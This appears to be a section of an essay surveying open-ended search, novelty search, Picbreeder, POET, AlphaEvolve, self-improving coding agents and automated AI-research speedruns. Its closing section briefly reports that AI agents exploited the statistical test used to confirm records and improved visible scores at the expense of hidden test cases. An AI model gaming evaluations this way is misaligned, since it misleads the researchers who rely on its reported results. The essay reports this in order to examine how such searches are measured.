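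Finding Chinchilla's rule took more computation, but still far less than evolution did. The whole study used much less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about what it would have taken if all of the roughly 400 models had matched the largest model, at 16 billion parameters, and the largest training run, at 500 billion tokens.

These totals leave out failed projects, which could have used far more computation than the successes. But the largest known AI data centre could supply only about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, more than twelve orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. Even with any plausible allowance for failures, the search that produced today's methods used far less computation than rerunning evolution would.

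A defender of the search thesis can reply that researchers have found the easy designs and that the crucial one is of a different kind. Past success can't rule this out. But the thesis then depends on there being some ability that models still lack as they get larger and their designs improve. The best candidate is probably the ability to learn quickly from a few examples and retain what was learned.

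### The capability trend to November 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest measure of how fast scale and design together are improving models. Epoch AI based it on the method of Ho and colleagues. Anthropic's internal version adds many of its own tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the public index when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new one later that month. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Fable 5.2 scored above that trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point.

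The trend roughly doubled in steepness in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. In a 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have got the same single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code, but OpenAI's came before agents were good enough to explain it.

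If that is right, the largest recent change in the speed of progress came from a new way of using computation, and the effect could fade once companies have exhausted that method. But the data for individual companies are sparse, and Anthropic could have benefited from both reinforcement learning and coding agents.

A high score on the index doesn't mean that a model can do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

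## Does searching without a fixed objective find what directed training misses?

Developers have made nearly all recent progress in AI by training systems to improve a score. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two computer scientists, think this works badly for distant goals, because the designs that lead to such a goal often don't resemble it. A search that keeps only the candidates closest to the goal will discard those designs. They call an objective deceptive if it steers the search towards dead ends. Sparse parity is a different problem because the score gives the search no direction at all.

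Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the tube, and to escape, you have to push them together first. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps. If, two billion years ago, a breeder had set out to produce human intelligence by keeping the microbes that did best on an intelligence test, the breeder would have had no reason to keep the first microbes that formed many-celled bodies.

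Some biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, doubt that natural selection is the main reason life became more complex. On this controversial view, strong selection can hold complexity back because it removes departures from designs that already work. If they are right, evolution produced complex life partly because many odd designs survived.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley's alternative is novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It works like this:

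1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour with a few numbers, such as the place where a robot stopped.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours among the current candidates and an archive of past ones.
3. Calculate the average distance to those k behaviours, which is the candidate's novelty score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next candidates from those with the highest scores, and stop if one happens to reach the goal.

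In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. A two-legged robot that falls over in a new way gets a high score at first. Once the archive contains most ways of falling, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. In a simulated walking task, novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those from a search that rewarded walking.

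In the best-known test, a small neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze, with a fixed time to reach the exit. Lehman and Stanley bred the networks with an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. One version rewarded robots for stopping close to the exit, measured in a straight line, so dead ends near the exit scored well. Another rewarded them for stopping somewhere new, and a third picked parents at random. They ran each version 40 times, with up to 250,000 candidate networks per run.

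| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no more useful than choosing parents at random. When novelty search succeeded, it needed about 35,000 candidates on average. A better objective, such as the remaining distance along the corridors, would also have worked. But writing that objective requires knowing the route already, and nobody knows the route to general intelligence.

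Novelty search needs some knowledge too, because someone has to choose how to describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position, which also determines whether it has reached the exit. When they removed two outer walls, robots could stop somewhere new just by moving into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search guided by the objective. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) argues more generally that when very many behaviours are possible, novelty search can spend most of its effort on ones that lead to nothing useful.

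The search can still work when there are many possible behaviours. In another test, Lehman and Stanley described each run with 400 numbers by recording the robot's position 200 times, and the search did about as well as before. They think this is because NEAT tries simple networks first, and simple networks can't produce most of the possible aimless paths. Searching for novelty seems to help when a candidate has to learn something useful in order to be different. In the closed maze, it had to learn to avoid walls. A computer program can print new strings of random digits forever without becoming more capable, so a search for general intelligence would need a much better description of behaviour, and nobody has found one.

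Comparisons between quality diversity methods and objective-driven search are also incomplete. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) points out that most studies compare these methods with a search for a single objective. Few compare them with a search that pursues several objectives at once, which might escape many of the same dead ends.

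### Pictures that nobody planned

In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of mutated offspring. Users could publish the results for others to breed further. According to Stanley in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, over 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 images in seven years. The images included convincing butterflies, cars and faces.

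Each image came from its own small neural network, which NEAT had grown. The network takes a point's position and distance from the centre, and returns the point's brightness or colour. Running it on every point draws the picture.

One of the most famous images is a skull. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users chose those images because they liked them, without planning to make a skull. The skull took 74 generations, or about 1,100 images.

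Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six of these images again. They used the same algorithm and kind of network, but replaced the users with a score for resemblance to the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with 150 candidates per generation for up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
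|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The 20 attempts to reproduce the skull tested 90 million candidates, and all failed. Even the successful attempts at other pictures produced needlessly complex networks. The new crescent networks had 26 connections on average, while the original had seven. A more accurate measure of resemblance probably wouldn't have helped, because the ancestors of the more complex pictures didn't look like them.

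This comparison doesn't fairly show that search without an objective takes tens of thousands of times less work, because Picbreeder's users only had to find something they liked, while the second search had to find one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley accept that it would be virtually impossible for a person to breed the skull again from scratch. Finding the skull with so little work therefore shows that interesting pictures are easy to find, but it doesn't show that a picture chosen in advance is. If general intelligence needs a rare structure, Picbreeder gives little reason to hope that undirected search would find it.

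Picbreeder's users also guided its search. People easily see faces and animals in vague shapes, and users relied on that ability every time they picked a parent image. Their sense of what is interesting came from evolution and a lifetime of learning, so the search was far from blind even though it had no fixed objective.

Later work suggests that the real problem was discarding everything that didn't yet resemble the target, rather than the target itself. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) tried quality diversity, which keeps a large collection of good but different candidates. It matched pictures that users had bred far better than a search for resemblance alone did. Gradient descent can also copy the skull exactly if it starts with a suitable network.

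### Obstacle courses that grow with the walkers

A search can also invent its own problems. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that creates obstacle courses and trains a simulated two-legged walker for each one. It begins with flat ground and then repeats three steps:

- It makes random changes to courses that a walker can already finish, and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard. It prefers those that differ most from earlier courses.
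- It trains each walker on its own course with evolution strategies, which score many noisy copies of a network.
- From time to time it tests walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a walker if another one does better.

POET produced courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, along with walkers that scored above the success threshold of 230 on them. Wang and colleagues then used the same training method to train new walkers directly on three of these courses. They did five runs per course, each with up to 16,000 steps and 512 noisy copies per step. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty.

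Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers only needed easier courses first by training them on courses that became steadily more like the target. This also failed on many of the hardest courses. Swapping walkers between courses was essential, because a skill learned on one kind of ground sometimes solved a problem on another, and nobody could have predicted which skills would transfer.

The comparison somewhat favours POET because it used courses that POET had already solved. Direct training might also have done better with a smaller penalty for falling. But POET's walkers faced the same penalty and got past the obstacles, so their varied practice gave them something that direct training lacked.

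POET uses directed training within an undirected search. It trains every walker to improve a score, but the outer loop that chooses the courses has no fixed goal. Pretraining a language model may get much of the same benefit from human writing, which contains problems at many levels of difficulty that can serve as stepping stones. Stanley and Lehman's argument doesn't apply directly to pretraining, because next-word prediction doesn't measure how close a model is to general intelligence. It applies more clearly to training that rewards a model only for solving a very hard problem.

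### Do the right answers hide a disordered network?

Directed training might organise a network badly even if it produces the right behaviour. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) propose that this often happens when gradient descent trains a network to meet one fixed objective. They call the result a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network uses separate pieces for what should be one idea, such as one piece for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing a person's hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind them.

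Their main evidence is the Picbreeder skull. They converted its network into one with regular layers, which drew exactly the same picture. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random connection strengths, to copy the skull. The two pictures look identical.

The networks are very different inside. Because the input is a flat grid of points, Kumar and colleagues could draw what each neuron does as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early, and later neurons build on it to form the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that shows no symmetry until the final layer.

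Kumar and colleagues also changed one connection at a time. In the bred network, changing some connections opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changes distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They chose examples that showed each network at its best and published all the others. They also changed many connections together in random directions, in case changing them one at a time had hidden meaningful structure in the trained network, and the difference remained.

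They suggest that the order of learning explains this. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between generations 20 and 36, long before the skull appeared, and every later change built on that symmetry. The network trained directly on the finished picture by gradient descent learned the two halves separately.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. The trained network was trained on a single skull image, and its task did not reward learning that skulls are usually symmetrical or that mouths open. A large model is trained on an enormous number of examples, and one general rule may be the easiest way to predict them all. The bred network also started tiny and had only 57 connections when it produced the skull, while the trained one could use every connection between its layers from the start. Some of the trained network's disorder may come from its many spare connections.

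Kumar and colleagues accept many of these limits. They say more data, other architectures or changes to gradient descent might reduce the disorder, and they don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better in general. They also think the fixed objective may matter more than gradient descent, since Woolley and Stanley's networks, which NEAT evolved without gradients, were bloated too.

Large models provide some evidence. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. In spring 2025, OpenAI's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's hand with one. These failures show that a model can have a skill in one setting and lack it in another, but they don't establish that the training method was to blame, since the models may have seen fewer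 examples of one setting.

Kumar and colleagues reply that a newer model that stops making such a mistake may still be disordered inside. That is possible, but then good behaviour alone can't count against the hypothesis. A better test would be to look inside large models or, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, to train small networks on one skull, then two, then thousands, and see whether the disorder goes away.

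The hypothesis makes one prediction about behaviour, that models should be clumsy at the edge of human knowledge, where examples are rare and a general rule matters most. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against this, at least in a field where a model can make many attempts and check the results. Models are poor at learning after training, which fits the hypothesis better, but a simpler explanation is that developers normally freeze the parameters.

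Kumar and colleagues also worry that pretraining presents material in the wrong order for skills to build on one another. A child learns arithmetic before calculus, but a language model is trained on both from the start and might develop a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus. Sorting all the data by hand would be impossible. Kumar and colleagues suspect that people avoid the problem partly by ignoring what they aren't ready to learn.

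### Replacing Picbreeder's users with a model

If people's sense of what is interesting guided Picbreeder, a model trained on human data might be able to guide it too. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site and let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the images (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). They ran 2,000 breeding sessions per experiment and repeated each experiment six times. They measured how varied the published pictures were in appearance and subject, and how well they covered a list of 1,824 common objects.

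| Who chose the images | Variety of appearance | Variety of subject | Match to common objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Gemini, standard settings | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |

With standard settings, Gemini made more recognisable pictures than random choice did, but hardly more varied ones. It kept returning to the same subjects, including dozens of near-identical foxes. When given its ten previous steps, it filled the collection with soda cans. Giving it a different personality in each session, drawn from a list of 1,000, brought it close to the human scores. But 10–20% of the resulting pictures were noisy patterns that mean nothing to a person, which may have raised the score for variety of subject.

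People also seemed to make bolder leaps. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a similar one from Gemini went from a bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car. Earle and colleagues think longer runs and better combinations of settings might narrow the gap.

Gemini also bred a skull, which gives a small test of the disorder hypothesis. According to the project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, when single connections in the network behind it were changed, the picture mostly remained a skull and changed fairly smoothly. But the network had no clear controls for the mouth or eyes, unlike the one people had bred. So breeding without a target seems to explain some of the order, and the choices people made may explain the rest, though one skull of each kind is very little evidence.

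### Is open-endedness essential?

The strongest claim for this kind of search comes from a group at Google DeepMind. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Suppose the observer has seen everything up to time t and tries to predict what the system will produce at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction. The two conditions are then:

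- **Novel:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnable:** seeing more of the history always helps, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random noise fails the first test, because an observer soon learns all there is to know about the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because past channels don't help to predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which couldn't learn from it.

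Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, because people and societies gain knowledge through open-ended invention and a superhuman system would have to do this better. This convincingly describes what such an AI could do, but it doesn't show that the AI must come from an open-ended search. Ordinary training might produce a system that makes discoveries once it is running.

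They also argue that a fixed training dataset can't stay novel forever and contains few full records of how people made discoveries, including the ideas that failed. A dataset that taught discovery may be possible, but they doubt that anyone could collect one efficiently in advance. They expect a system to learn faster by forming hypotheses, testing them and using the results.

They also predicted that improvement from scaling on such data alone would soon level off. This was partly right. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training in which models learned from their own attempts, but progress from pretraining then sped up again. People still choose the problems and rewards for the later training, so it has only some of the features that Hughes and colleagues recommend.

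They accept that a model trained on fixed data could in principle keep combining ideas in new ways if something outside it checked the results. The mathematics of 2026 came close to this, with a proof checker testing the results.

So far, open-ended systems have stopped producing anything new fairly quickly. POET can vary only the stumps, gaps, steps and roughness of its courses, so it will run out of challenges once its walkers can handle every combination. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which presents a successor, says the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation. DeepMind's AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated three-dimensional world, had 25 billion possible tasks, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of its network.

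## Can the search for new designs be automated at an affordable cost?

POET and similar systems generate new problems, but people still design the learner. Clune proposed automating that too, with "AI-generating algorithms" that would find their own architectures, learning rules and training environments. He thought generating the environments was the hardest and least understood part, and described POET as a first step towards it. Researchers might still have to supply some building blocks, such as the kinds of artificial neuron.

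Clune's main argument came from the history of machine learning. Programmers first tried to write computer vision systems by hand. Then they wrote only the parts that detect edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, networks learned the whole task from data and did better. Clune expected that the design of the networks themselves would also be learned. He also found the task of combining components by hand daunting, since even the most ambitious systems of the time combined only about six to thirteen. Fifty optional components allow 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations.

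Developments since then partly support him. During pretraining, language models pick up a way of learning that nobody designed, which is close to what he wanted from a search for learning rules. But people designed the transformer, and human writing has provided much of what he expected generated environments to provide.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested how much a nearly blind search could find. Each candidate was a short program in three parts. "Setup" prepared the memory, "Predict" turned an input into an answer, and "Learn" changed the memory after the program received the correct answer. Every line applied one of 65 operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The operations were ones people typically learn by high school, and they excluded derivatives and everything specific to machine learning.

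The search began with a population of empty programs and repeated four steps:

1. Pick ten programs at random and find the best of them.
2. Copy it.
3. Usually, change the copy at random by adding or removing a line, rewriting one of the three parts, or altering what a line works on.
4. Add the copy to the population and remove the oldest program.

Real and colleagues tested how often random programs could fit a simple linear formula. They made the task easier by fixing the length of the programs and allowing only the operations needed, but only one program in 10^7 beat a standard method trained by gradient descent. Evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling, so it needed about two million candidates per success. On harder tasks, good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12, and evolution's advantage over random sampling grew.

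Random sampling found no successful program for data generated by a small neural network, but evolution did. With one task, the evolved program had the right connection strengths written into it. With 100 tasks, no fixed set of strengths would work, and evolution produced a 14-line program that learns by gradient descent. An undirected search can therefore discover a directed method, at least when the method is short and the search is limited to the right operations.

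Real and colleagues then allowed nearly all the operations and programs of any length, and used tiny photographs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new tasks. The best one classified 84.1% of test pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method. It added noise to its inputs and kept the size of its gradients constant, two techniques that people already used.

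Some discoveries clearly weren't luck. When programs had little time to train, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls during training, compared with only three of 30 when programs had ten times as long.

This search took little compute. It used 10,000 processor cores, each of which could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, or about 10^13 candidates or more in total over the usual five days. If a core does 10^10 FLOP per second, the search used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, twice the compute used to train the original transformer. It could test so many candidates because each was a few lines long and learned from very small pictures.

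Its designers still built in a lot. They separated learning from prediction, supplied vectors and matrices, and wrote the procedure that trained and tested each program. The language they chose couldn't express convolution, a standard technique for images, and the search would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. They also had to tidy the results by hand, because some evolved formulas happened to give good settings only for the tasks in the search. The result was roughly a 1980s neural network with a few later improvements, which is impressive for something built from high-school mathematics but very far from a language model.

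### When random search does nearly as well

Most earlier work on automated design had searched much smaller spaces. The candidates were arrangements of layers that experts had already designed, and gradient descent trained each one. Real and colleagues cite several studies, including Li and Talwalkar's 2019 comparison of methods for searching such spaces, in which advanced methods often did only slightly better than random sampling.

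Random search succeeded because researchers had filled these search spaces with good designs. Better search spaces also cut the hardware needed for comparable experiments from hundreds of graphics chips to one in about two years. Clune had pointed out that architecture search held the records on two well-known image tests, and saw this as a sign that automated design was overtaking people. But the success of random search suggests that much of the credit belongs to the people who chose the building blocks.

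Directed training can also run the outer loop. Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in Nature in 2025 that they had used it to discover a reinforcement learning rule. A network set the learning targets for a population of game-playing agents, and the researchers used gradients to adjust that network so that the agents would learn to score higher. The resulting rule beat all existing hand-made rules on a standard set of Atari games and outperformed several leading ones on tests not used to discover it.

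This is one of the clearest cases against the signal claim, because it shows that a gradient can improve a learning rule as well as a set of connection strengths. The result is limited, though, because people chose the overall form of the agents and the games provided frequent scores. A rule for learning from a few examples over several years would give a much weaker and slower signal.

### Letting a language model propose the changes

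A language model can replace random mutation. The system shows the model a program and its score, and asks for a better version. Evolution in AutoML-Zero needed about two million candidates to find a good program for the linear task. A current language model can write one at the first attempt, because people solved this task long ago and have described the solution many times. For a design that nobody has described, how many fewer candidates the model needs depends on how much the design resembles known ones.

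The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe how it works:

1. A person describes the problem, writes a simple starting program, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution.
2. The system takes some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
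3. A language model proposes changes.
4. The system runs each new program and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best working programs go into the database, which also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

AlphaEvolve has found results that people had missed. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. Other researchers have used it to prove that certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, are hard to solve even approximately.

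Setting up the search takes more work than it seems to. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. The search itself doesn't need Google's resources. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and reports that models whose weights anyone can download gave good results for their cost.

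### What these searches change

A better score can come from a new method, or from the same method with better settings. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart by recording 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-like systems on 16 mathematical and programming problems and having a language model label every change.

The systems' most common change was adjusting a number already in the program. Changes to a program's basic structure were more likely to help, but the systems made them less often. Bringing in existing software was also among the most helpful kinds of change, although the labels for that kind were unreliable. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

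Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only six changes from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. Most of the other rounds went into dead ends. This is wasteful, but far less wasteful than testing millions of candidates for every success.

Selection may also add less than its prominence suggests. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. They add that evolutionary methods sometimes clearly beat sampling many independent answers, but that this depends heavily on the task, the starting program and the model. As with architecture search, the search method seems to add less when the source of candidates is good, and here that source is a model trained on human writing.

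### An agent that rewrites its own tools

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, turned a search of this kind on the searching program itself. Clune was one of the researchers. Their system starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores make an agent more likely to be chosen, and having many offspring makes it less likely.
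2. Give the parent the records of its own test attempts, and have it propose an improvement.
3. Have the parent add that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, beginning with ten easy checks on whether it can still edit code.
5. Keep every agent that still works, including those that score badly.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and ways to handle long inputs. The system did worse when a fixed agent made all the changes, or when each agent had to build on the latest version instead of choosing from the archive. The second comparison supports Lehman and Stanley's main point, that it helps to keep stepping stones.

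But the underlying language model and the rules for choosing parents never changed. Zhang and colleagues had also started with a deliberately basic agent, which left plenty of easy improvements. So the search found better ways to use an existing model, which is useful but a much smaller task than finding a new learning algorithm. The researchers say an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but they left this for later because training is expensive.

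*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects parents by how productive their whole line of descendants is. This addresses a weakness of selecting parents by their own scores, since the agent that is best at programming today may not be the best starting point for later improvements.

The language model reduces the number of candidates enormously:

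| Search | Source of changes | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero, largest experiments | Random edits | about 10^13 |
| One run studied by Pelleriti and colleagues | Language model | about 100 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Language model | 80 |

The table shows why a guided search is practical even when each candidate takes minutes or hours to evaluate, but it can't show how much a language model would save on a single problem, because these searches had different goals.

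### AI agents as AI researchers

By 2026, companies were using such agents to improve the training of language models. One popular test is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model of 124 million parameters. In one version, competitors try to reach a fixed error in as few training steps as possible. They may change the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), the starting values and other settings, but not the architecture or data.

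In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in the spring. The better agent got the number of steps down to 2,930, beating the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they relied on ideas that people kept publishing during the competition. The company's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

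In one stage, every idea had to pass a check for novelty. The agents produced plenty of ideas, but none improved the result. This may be partly because they sometimes tested a new optimiser without first adjusting its learning rate, which could make a good idea look bad.

All this took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At the chip's rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, that is at most 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/2,000 of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the total is about $42,000, excluding the cost of the language models.

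Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August, reported a larger test with 153 runs and 18 models. This time the agents had no internet access, so they couldn't copy new entries. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best public result was 2,600.

| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
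| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |

The results are noisy. Two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, so the small differences in the middle of the table mean little, but Fable 5's lead is large. Stronger models have come out since.

Nearly all the models proposed similar ideas, but the best ones gained more from them by experimenting carefully. They repeated borderline tests, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Simple selection would discard both changes in such a pair. In Raj's terms, this is a leap with an R of about two, and the model made it by choosing which pairs to try.

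None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This surprised Prime Intellect, which couldn't tell whether the cause was a limit of the models or of the competition. The competition is a plausible cause, because its fixed architecture and data leave little room for a radically new design. The gains were also modest. Fable 5's recipe needed 17% fewer steps than the one it started from, and the best public entry needed 21% fewer.

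### Results from Recursive

Agents had more freedom in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), which the company published in June. Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. The company reported records on three tests:

| Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
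|---|---|---|
| Lowest error after five minutes of training on one chip (bits per byte) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Time to train a small language model to a set error | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed of 235 low-level chip programs (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The previous best on the first task came from dozens of people working with hundreds of agents. Recursive's version reached an earlier quality standard in about 1.3 times less training time than theirs. The second result saved only 3%, but on a leaderboard that people had been improving for two years.

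The system changed architectures as well as settings. One of its largest gains came from giving the model a richer memory of the last few words. This was the closest any of these projects came to finding new structure in a language model, but the starting design already had a similar, simpler memory, and the final result combined many modest changes.

Recursive also started its system from a plain transformer. The error fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. The company rightly cautions that the underlying models may already have learned many of the techniques, so the result may not show that the system rediscovered years of progress from scratch.

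In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, language models proposed research ideas, and a system tested them in real experiments. The models often had meaningful ideas, but their results usually levelled off early, after which more attempts helped little. Training the models on the outcomes with reinforcement learning improved the average idea but not the best ones, because the models learned to propose simple, safe changes. This is a drawback in research, where one excellent idea can be more valuable than many decent ones.

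### How much of a researcher's job can agents do?

Companies' own records cover a wider range of work than these competitions. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of the research tasks assigned by staff that would take a person two to four hours.

Agents' success varies a lot with the type of work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) itself describes their performance as uneven. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Agents also need more help with longer tasks. Fortune reported in September 2026 that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight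 hours.

These figures cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which are probably the more suitable ones. They are also weak evidence about whole projects. If a project consisted of five such tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would finish it unaided only 2% of the time. The success rate can be far higher when a person checks each stage, as OpenAI's researchers seem to do. They also still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

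Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results. Both points fit the speedruns, where people chose the target and wrote the test.

Coding agents are expensive but affordable for a large company. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers each run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for them. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost about $5.8 million over 250 working days. Amazon has announced a multi-year computing deal with Recursive worth $410 million. At $3 per chip-hour, that would buy about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for 100 million experiments the size of those in the spring speedrun.

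A hundred million experiments is a small number for a blind search, though it would be huge for a guided one. If each experiment were a fresh guess at a missing design, we could expect to find the design only if it took no more than about 27 bits to specify, all of which had to be right together. That is enough to specify about four operations from AutoML-Zero's list of 65, but not what they operate on.

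### What a quick score leaves out

Every successful search described here had a score that a computer could calculate quickly, and people often had to prevent cheating on it. In earlier speedruns, some agents had exploited the statistical test for a record, so Prime Intellect fixed the number of training runs that counted. Recursive had to remove minor cheats from the previous best entry before comparing results. Pelleriti and colleagues tested programs on hidden cases and found that two of the four systems had improved the visible score at the expense of the real one on at least 30% of the problems checked.

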